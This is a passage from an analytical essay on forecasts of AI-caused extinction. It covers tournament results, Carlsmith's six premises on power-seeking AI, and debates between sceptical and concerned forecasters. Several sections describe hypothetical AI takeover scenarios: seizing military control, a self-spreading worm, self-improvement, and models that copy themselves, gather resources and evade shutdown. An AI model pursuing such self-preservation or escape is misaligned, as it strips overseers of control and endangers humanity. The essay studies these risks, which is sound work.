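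Other forecasters expected governments to accept AI control of military systems despite the risks. Armed forces want to respond faster to suspected attacks and may wrongly conclude that AI would make fewer mistakes than officers do. Outside the military, people may gradually hand over vital systems because AI is cheaper and more convenient.

AI could also get access without anyone's permission. One team imagined a military program to build a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The new software passes a test in which it takes over a foreign country's control systems and starts a nuclear war, then does it for real to prove itself. Another team thought an AGI could spread to cloud computers. These scenarios weaken the sceptics' case because a ban on AI in nuclear command would not prevent them. One team also observed that a single careless developer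 could be enough, so precautions would have to work everywhere.

### Whether people will stop them in time

Sceptics expected people to resist an AI system that tried to kill everyone. The system would probably need its own supply of computer chips, minerals and robots, and people would try to destroy these while it was building them up. One team listed the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan as likely opponents. Others expected governments to regulate AI once it became dangerous, and one forecaster hoped that the countries where most AI researchers want to live would restrict the riskiest research. AI would also help defenders, for example by designing treatments for new diseases, although producing the treatments would take time.

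All of this depends on having enough warning. Forecasters with higher estimates worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement helps it make the next. One forecaster guessed that this feedback loop would need 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms. The top of that range is ten billion times the bottom, so it is almost no help in predicting when the loop would begin. Another team feared that merely quadrupling the size of a model might unexpectedly produce AGI before companies or governments had prepared for it.

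People might not act even if they were warned. One team thought people would dismiss the threat because it seemed strange, and would be too worried about personal dangers such as car accidents or cancer to pay much attention to one they shared with everyone else. This question came up in practice in 2026, when members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about whether Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model made government restrictions more or less likely.

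The sceptics may also be wrong to picture armies fighting a single hostile machine. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher whose 2021 report on AI risk was later the subject of a forecasting exercise, described a world in which many misaligned systems compete with one another but are together much more capable than people and the AI tools people still control. Humanity could lose power in such a world without any single system taking over, and there might be no obvious moment or target for a military response.

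### Whether anything could kill everyone

The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors was one of the sceptics' main reasons for giving low probabilities of extinction. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who don't depend on the rest of civilisation. Another argued that an AI fighting governments would have little reason to track down isolated villagers in Papua New Guinea, just as humans have never tried to exterminate the world's raccoons, which pose little threat to them.

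This is a good argument against extinction through war. It is much weaker against a change to the whole planet, such as a loss of oxygen, which would also kill people in the Sahara. An AI might also have a reason to look for survivors, and *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants gave AI the highest extinction risk because, unlike a pandemic, it could hunt survivors down. Some teams added that advanced AI might invent weapons nobody has yet imagined, a possibility that is hard to rule out or assign a probability to.

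Judging by the medians, this link explains little of the gap between the groups. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives about one in four for the AI experts, not far from the superforecasters' one in six. But the experts' probability of catastrophe was more than five times the superforecasters', so the two groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity. Some people who are very worried about AI also doubt that a takeover would kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that the chance of human extinction within 300 years of an AI takeover is about 25%.

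### Human misuse as a separate route

People could also use AI to commit mass murder. The intent would come from a person or government, so the AI would not need to have its own aims or escape human control. The usual example is a pathogen engineered with AI's help.

Teams that doubted this danger argued that an attacker needs more than intelligence. Designing a new pathogen takes many laboratory experiments, and someone then has to produce and spread it. One team doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could kill a tenth of humanity this way, especially without the intended victims' cooperation.

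The organisers left pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, but they included them in a later survey. The superforecasters' median probabilities for engineered pathogens by 2100, whether or not AI helped to make them, were 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. These figures imply that about one such catastrophe in 80 would end in extinction, compared with one in six for AI. This fits the argument about remote populations, because a disease cannot seek out the people it has missed. If AI makes attacks with engineered pathogens easier, it should therefore raise the probability of catastrophe by much more than the probability of extinction.

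### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's six premises

Unlike the tournament, a separate exercise collected a probability for each link. It used the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns "APS systems", which have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and are strategically aware, meaning they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He divided the path from such systems to disaster into six premises, each assuming the ones before it. He multiplied his probabilities for these premises to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%.

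Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review the report. Twenty-one of them gave estimates separately in September 2022. The company classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts, and the group made its final revisions in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares the final medians with his own estimates.

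| Premise | Carlsmith's original estimate | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
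| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters' direct estimate of the whole | – | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final median estimates were higher than Carlsmith's on whether people could build such systems, whether they would want to, and whether alignment would be hard. The combined probability of these premises was 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. For the remaining premises, which cover the steps from deployment to catastrophe, it was 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. So these superforecasters thought people might well have both the means and the motive to build hard-to-align AI, but that such AI was very unlikely to permanently take power from humanity.

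*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2023 collaboration, similarly found that the sceptics' best cruxes tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while the concerned group's tended to concern alignment.

Some of the disagreement about disempowerment may be about how capable the systems would be. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, but AGI only a 40% chance of existing by then. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ enough for both estimates to be consistent, though perhaps not enough to justify such a large gap. If the superforecasters pictured APS systems as much weaker than AGI, it would be natural for them to doubt that such systems could overpower humanity. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control would cause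 extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's future potential by 2200, well above the 1% chance they gave Carlsmith's argument of holding by 2070.

The last premise, that permanent disempowerment would destroy humanity's potential, depends partly on a person's values, so Carlsmith thinks he has less reason to defer to forecasters on it than on the others. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% makes only a modest difference, raising the product of their estimates for all the premises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

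The superforecasters also disagreed with each other, which the medians don't show. In September 2022, their probabilities for a failure costing over $1 trillion ranged from 0.001% to 100%. Their probabilities for the whole argument ranged from almost zero to 15%, apart from one reviewer who answered "20% or around 0%".

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the results. He hadn't found the reviewers' written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-run questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also expected many thoughtful people to give lower estimates than his. Still, he accepted that the superforecasters' disagreement should make him less confident, because he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him.

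### How a chain of premises can mislead

Modest disagreements about each link in the argument become large ones when the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives each of six links an 80% chance gets 0.8⁶, or 26%, for the whole chain. Someone who gives each link 40% gets 0.4%, a 64-fold difference. Two people can therefore read the same arguments, disagree mildly about each one, and still differ over whether extinction is a serious danger or a remote possibility.

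Critics argue that long chains also push estimates down, partly because the links are correlated. Suppose powerful AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six links has a 90% chance of holding, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Someone who judges each link separately will estimate 60% for each and 4.7% for the chain. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶, or about 27%.

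The mistake in this example is using 60% for every link. Each link that holds is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the next one should get a higher probability. The correct figures begin at 60%, 75% and 84%, and multiplying the first six gives 27%. Carlsmith asked for this kind of probability, with each premise estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. When this is done properly, correlation between the premises doesn't bias the result downward, but people may not raise their later estimates enough.

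People may also avoid extreme probabilities. If each of six links has a 99% chance, the whole chain has a 94% chance, but a cautious forecaster who gives each link 90% will get 53%. But someone who gives 10% to a link whose true chance is 0.1% will make the result a hundred times too high.

In its survey, Good Judgment asked reviewers whether multiplying their answers gave a very different number from estimating the risk of catastrophe directly. For a few, it did. One reviewer's answers multiply to about 0.4%, but that reviewer put the overall risk at 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, against an overall estimate of 5%. The group medians don't show a consistent bias. In May 2023 the direct estimate of 1% was five times the product of the medians, as the critics would expect, but in September 2022 it was only a third of the product. These comparisons are rough because they are calculated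 from group medians.

Another objection is that a single chain covers only one route to disaster. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. This is a good reason not to treat Carlsmith's 5% as the total risk from AI, which also includes human misuse. But the objection doesn't show that 5% is too low for the route he described, and anyone who adds routes has to defend a probability for each.

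Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the report and put the risk above 77%, thought Carlsmith had the structure backwards because survival requires many things to all go right. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly argues that the report should focus on how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than on how it might avoid catastrophe. If reaching that state takes six successes with an 80% chance each, humanity has only a 26% chance of reaching it.

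But a chain of successes can mislead in the same way, because a government competent enough to pass good safety laws is also more likely to enforce them. Treating these successes as independent makes survival look less likely than it is. A forecaster could estimate the risk both ways. If one method gives a 0.4% chance of disaster and the other gives 74%, at least some of the probabilities must be wrong. But the format of Carlsmith's report probably explains little of the gap with Soares, because the superforecasters' direct estimate was still only 1%.

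### Surveys of AI researchers and safety leaders

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed far more AI specialists than the tournament did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues answered. The median researcher gave about a 5% chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. That is close to the tournament experts' 3%, but the 5% also covers extremely bad outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as forthcoming.

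People attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave much higher estimates in a February 2026 survey. The 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their answers ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

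These respondents had mostly chosen careers in reducing such risks, so the survey was likely to find high estimates. One critic thought the people at the summit represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The respondents' risk estimates still varied widely. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation.

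The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, which some respondents wanted to separate. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose power. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if people like us no longer existed. Because of the broader question and the choice of respondents, the 25% can't be compared directly with the tournament experts' 3%, and the difference doesn't show that experts became more worried between 2022 and 2026.

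## Why debate did not bring sceptical and concerned forecasters together

Participants in the 2022 tournament argued for four months, and the organisers paid prizes for explanations that persuaded others. But Karger and colleagues report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views.

In theory, the disagreement should not have lasted. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior (the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence) and revise it by the rules of probability. Each must also know the other's forecast, know that the other reasons correctly, and know that the other knows all this. Under those conditions, each person's forecast is evidence for the other. A forecaster at 0.1% who learns that an equally good reasoner is at 20% should suspect that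 this person has seen something important, and should revise their own forecast.

Real forecasters may not meet Aumann's conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful. People may also fail to exchange evidence properly, or may not trust each other's reasoning. The 2023 adversarial collaboration gives some evidence about which of these problems occurred.

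### What eight weeks of argument changed

The 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants chose how many hours to work and were paid hourly for up to ten hours a week. Individual totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, the most the organisers would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31.

Rosenberg and colleagues also gave the sceptics extra reading on the danger, including Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays arguing that AI could transform the world within decades. The researchers held three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Moderators ran about 35 hour-long calls between members of the two groups.

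| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the debate caused little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, which was released shortly before the project began. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. One had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, four lowered their forecasts and five raised them, not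 counting one whose forecast rose only because a typing error was corrected.

The median forecast for an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics, so the disagreement also wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated for either category. Some of those scholars had run studies together and learned when each side's theory held. The AI forecasters had no experiment to run, and exchanging arguments gave them little new evidence about what AI would do.

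### Whether the two groups had understood each other

After the tournament, several critics blamed poor engagement. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months, with a dozen other subjects to discuss, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within teams had tailed off. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared for intelligent people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype.

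The collaboration addressed most of these complaints, since it had a single topic, moderators and well-regarded specialists on the concerned side. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's own case with the other group's summary of it. Both groups summarised the other's case correctly. The concerned participants reported that sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps, considered it very hard to kill everyone, and distrusted theory without examples. The sceptics reported that the concerned group pointed to fast progress, unsolved problems in alignment and commercial pressure to be careless.

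One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. This is a serious gap, because someone who holds this view, as Nate Soares does, won't be reassured by a longer list of the steps needed for extinction.

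Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them, though only one sceptic and three concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the other group overall. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against misunderstanding as "moderate", which seems about right. More discussion of the same kind would probably not have closed a gap this large, but being able to list someone's arguments is a fairly low standard of understanding.

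### What the forecasters could learn by 2030

If the two groups agreed about what would make AI dangerous and disagreed only about whether it would happen soon, a few events before 2030 should settle much of the argument. The table lists the most informative questions for each group, leaving out those due after 2030. The last column gives the value of information as a percentage of its maximum, which is roughly the share of a person's uncertainty about catastrophe that they expect the answer to remove. All figures are medians.

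| Group | Event by 2030 | Chance of a "yes" | Forecast of catastrophe after a "yes" | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | The median superforecaster from the tournament gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 5% | 1% | 1.15% |
| Sceptics | Top superforecasters are more than 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
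| Sceptics | An AI deliberately, and without human direction, changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Sceptics | Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Sceptics | The US and China belong to a well-funded international body for AI safety | 15% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Concerned | At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their probability of catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 2.43% |
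| Concerned | Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% |
| Concerned | An evaluator concludes that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1.35% |
| Concerned | Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 1.51% |

For each group, the best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If people whose judgement they trust became more or less worried by 2030, participants would probably infer that those people had learned something, rather than just follow the crowd. But this trust didn't extend to the other group. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer wouldn't affect their forecast at all. One explained that these researchers thought very differently and had already failed to convince them, so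 a change of mind would matter only if the reasons for it were good.

Aumann's conditions fail most clearly when forecasters doubt each other's reasoning, because a forecast is evidence only to someone who thinks the forecaster reasons well. Learning whether alignment researchers had become less worried could even push the groups further apart. In the middle pair on this question, one person gave catastrophe a 30% chance and the other gave it a one-in-a-billion chance. The first would lower their forecast to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't, while the second wouldn't change theirs. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

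Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups' top cruxes don't overlap, apart from this shared interest in their own peers. That conclusion depends partly on how they rank the questions. They use the absolute value of information, which is tiny for anyone whose forecast is already close to zero. If the questions are ranked by the share of uncertainty they remove, the one about replication and shutdown comes second for the sceptics, at 0.90%. Many of the rankings may also be due to chance, because there were so few forecasters.

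McCaslin and colleagues found a similar difference in their interview-based search for cruxes. The superforecasters' most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Their second was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example through asset freezes affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The concerned experts also valued questions about concrete harm, but they cared more than the superforecasters did about whether anyone had aligned AI. One of their best questions was whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070.

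Neither study shows why the preferences differ. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, all the experts were concerned and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the preference for visible harm could come from forecasting experience or from doubting the risk. The 2023 collaboration has the same problem, because nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned group had been recruited as one.

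Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from whether American economic growth averages at least 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government requires tests of AI systems before release, or whether AI becomes a partisan issue. Some questions may have been badly designed. For example, both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final aims to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. But four published examples would have changed few minds, because participants thought such examples would be easy to produce.

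### Why the best crux was worth about one point

The question expected to bring the groups closest together was about METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, effectively acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Some version of this was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The next most common was the most unifying for only seven pairs.

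Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle, a sceptic and a concerned participant they call Blake and Yael. Blake puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake sees a 15% chance of a "yes" on the METR question and would hardly change the risk estimate after either answer. Yael sees a 31.5% chance of a "yes" and would raise the risk estimate to 30.5% after a "yes" or lower it to 19.4% after a "no". The gap would therefore widen to about 30.3 points after a "yes" and narrow to 19.2 after a "no".

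To get an expected gap, the researchers combine the two estimates of the chance of a "yes" by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%:

expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is one point less than today's gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger fall of 1.2 points, or about 5%.)

The fall is so small because Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by Yael's own estimates of their chances, must average out to the present 22.9%. The expected narrowing comes entirely from using the combined estimate of 22.2% for the chance of the worrying answer instead of Yael's 31.5%. Multiplying this 9.3-point difference by the 11.1 points between Yael's two possible forecasts gives the narrowing of about one point.

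A crux can resolve a large disagreement about risk only if the two people disagree strongly about whether an event will happen but agree about what the risk would be in either case. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think catastrophe is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happens would remove nearly all their disagreement.

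Few real pairs looked like this. The METR question came closest for a sceptic who gave a "yes" a 1% chance and a concerned participant who gave it 55%. It would remove 23% of their disagreement, on the logarithmic measure the researchers used. For the groups as a whole, most of the expected narrowing would come from a "no", which would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to about 23%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave that answer only a 1% chance.

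The concerned participants disagreed about whether a "yes" would be bad news. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the behaviour in time and that governments might respond, and for the median participant these effects cancelled out.

It is unclear whether any evaluator had reached the required conclusion by October 2026. The answer can't be "no" until the deadline at the end of 2030. It can be "yes" only if an evaluator publishes a judgement that covers all three abilities, so a model resisting shutdown in a laboratory test, or escaping from one, wouldn't be enough by itself. Even a clear "yes" might not persuade everyone. One sceptic pointed out that models could meet the condition "only barely", that they could have these abilities in the wild without using them there, and that a positive finding would probably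 lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

The 5% also applies to only one crux at a time. Nobody asked participants what they would believe if several alarming events happened together, though if METR reports self-replicating models, AI is probably also writing and releasing better AI. Several cruxes together could change people's forecasts much more than the single figures suggest, or they could add little because they provide much the same information.

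There are also good reasons to doubt participants' predictions about what would change their minds. Concerned participants forecast the chance of catastrophe if two AI disasters with rising death tolls occurred by 2030. Their median forecast was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI. If people misjudge their reactions this much, the events of the next few years might bring the groups closer together than the calculation implies, or move them further apart.

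### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes and much later dates. The outcomes included the loss of half the world's population, a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10, and extinction through misuse, accident or an AI's own intention.

| When one of these outcomes first happens because of AI | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
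|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

From the last row, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the concerned group gives severe harm a 40% chance over the next thousand years and the sceptics give it 30%. (The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, but medians from separate questions needn't add up to the overall figure.) The concerned group puts almost all of the risk in this century. The sceptics put most of it later, with 12% in the twenty-second century and about 2.4% per century after that.

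The groups' forecasts were closer when the survey changed both the type of harm and the deadline, so the result does not show that they agree about the danger and disagree only about the date. With the deadline still at 2100, moving from existential catastrophe to the wider set of harms cuts the ratio between the medians from about 167 to less than 5. Extending the deadline to 3023 then cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, the wider set increases the gap from about 20 to 27, and only the later deadline reduces it, to 10.

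The groups were also thinking of different disasters. The median concerned forecaster gave a 12% chance of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried about a large fall in well-being through misuse of AI, at 4% against 2%. Much of the agreement about "severe harm" may therefore hide a disagreement about whether people will die out or live badly. The 60% and 70% are also further apart than they look, because the median sceptic was more optimistic than at least three-quarters of the concerned group.

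Other answers are better evidence that timing matters. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would have at least as much power relative to humans as humans have relative to other species. The median concerned participant said 2045, the median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said never. Sceptics expected people to remain essential for a "long tail" of tasks, and thought AI would master physical work more slowly than mental work.

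Answers to a more extreme economic question show that timing can't be the whole explanation. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics' median was 2%. Every concerned forecaster gave a higher probability than every sceptic. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some saw such growth as proof that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought that people could get so much useful work out of AI only if they could control it. Finding out whether the growth happened would be very informative for the concerned group, but it would be expected to widen their disagreement with the sceptics.

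### Base rates and the burden of proof

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a century. The concerned participants thought it was that humans would continue to survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

Each view starts from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. The sceptics' choice of base rate leads to a low number, as a rough calculation shows. If humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries, a standard rule for events that have never happened (Laplace's rule of succession) gives a chance of 1/2,002, or about 0.05%, that it will go extinct in the next one. The median sceptic's forecast of 0.12% isn't far from that. The concerned participants would reply that none of those centuries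 contained a machine more capable than people, so surviving them is much better evidence about the risk from volcanoes and plagues than about the risk from AI.

Their own comparison was with the large mammals that vanished from most continents after humans arrived. This comparison also has weaknesses, since people are designing AI systems, and these systems won't compete with humans the way hunters competed with mammoths. Only one participant attributed a change of forecast to learning more about these extinctions, and that participant became less worried. Neither history is similar enough to AI to settle the argument, and the forecasters had not agreed on how to choose between them.

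They also disagreed about how far to trust theory that experience hasn't yet tested. "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," one sceptic said on a call. Several sceptics compared fears about AI to past false alarms or to clever thought experiments that had never proved anything. The concerned participants accepted that such arguments often fail, but one of them thought the argument for extinction risk was fairly simple: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, and they don't know how to control what it will want. The same participant said on a call that the future could go many ways, and "very few of them leave humans alive".

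Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary took up the same dispute. One suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain how it would happen, while sceptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. Another reader accepted this explanation but thought that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. The same reader added that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, that is strong evidence against it.

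This last point is reasonable, but it assumes the sceptics are good judges of arguments about the distant future, and their record comes mostly from questions about the next year or two. The same reader suspected AI safety researchers of bias, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. A third reader wanted to know whether the concerned group trusts multi-step arguments on other subjects, which the collaboration didn't test. If the group trusts them only for AI, the difference looks more like special pleading than a general worldview.

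An example from *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows how the burden of proof can affect an answer. A die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every side that could have a star will put it at 4/6. A forecaster who treats an unproven danger as absent reasons like the first person, and one who treats it as real until someone rules it out reasons like the second. A probability forecast should instead give the unseen sides some chance of having a star, and forecasters disagree about how large that chance is.

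Forecasters who start with different priors can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose they agree that a new finding is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. Someone at 0.1% would move to about 1%, and someone at 25% would move to about 77%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from about 25 points to 76. To bring the first person up to 25%, the finding would have to be about 333 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. Few arguments are that strong, so a two-month debate between sensible people with different starting points could easily leave their disagreement much as it was.

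### Unfamiliarity among AI experts

The collaboration's sceptics had spent weeks studying the case for AI risk, but many people who build AI have not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate experience or publications in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their knowledge of four AI safety concepts and said how far they agreed with nine statements about the risks.

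The respondents' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. The other saw it as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group generally knew less about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that humans can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

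Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it, but the correlations only weakly support this. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because someone who already worries about AI is more likely to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that Field also attended. This small group knew the concepts well and was much more worried than everyone else, so it may have produced a good part of the correlation.

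Field's survey also included an experiment, which is a better test of cause. Respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had caused the rise. Reading for less than five minutes is a very mild treatment, though, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

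The sceptics in the collaboration had much more exposure to the case for concern, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how their forecasts would have changed over the same two months without the debate. The participants had also already spent months on the subject in the tournament. Unfamiliarity with the arguments could still explain why some machine learning researchers dismiss the risk, but it is a poor explanation for superforecasters who could describe most of the case for concern after 80 hours of work and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

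Both samples limit how far these results apply. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The collaboration has a more basic problem, because the organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement. Anyone the tournament had persuaded to raise their forecast above 1% no longer qualified as a sceptic, so the project recruited sceptics who had already heard opposing arguments and resisted them. The concerned participants came through the funder and the effective altruism community, which has prioritised AI risk for years. People with less settled opinions might have changed their forecasts much more.

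The sceptical group was fairly typical of superforecasters. The tournament's median superforecaster gave extinction a 0.38% chance, so more than half of them fell within the group's 1% limit. The concerned group was much less typical of AI experts. The experts' median for extinction was 3%, and probably few of them would have given the 10% or more that the organisers looked for in 2023, even for the slightly broader outcome used then. The project is therefore good evidence about why a fairly ordinary superforecaster and a committed AI safety researcher fail to persuade each other. It is much weaker evidence about the larger number of specialists who put the risk at a few per cent, and nobody has run the same eight-week debate with them.

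## The speed of AI progress and society's response

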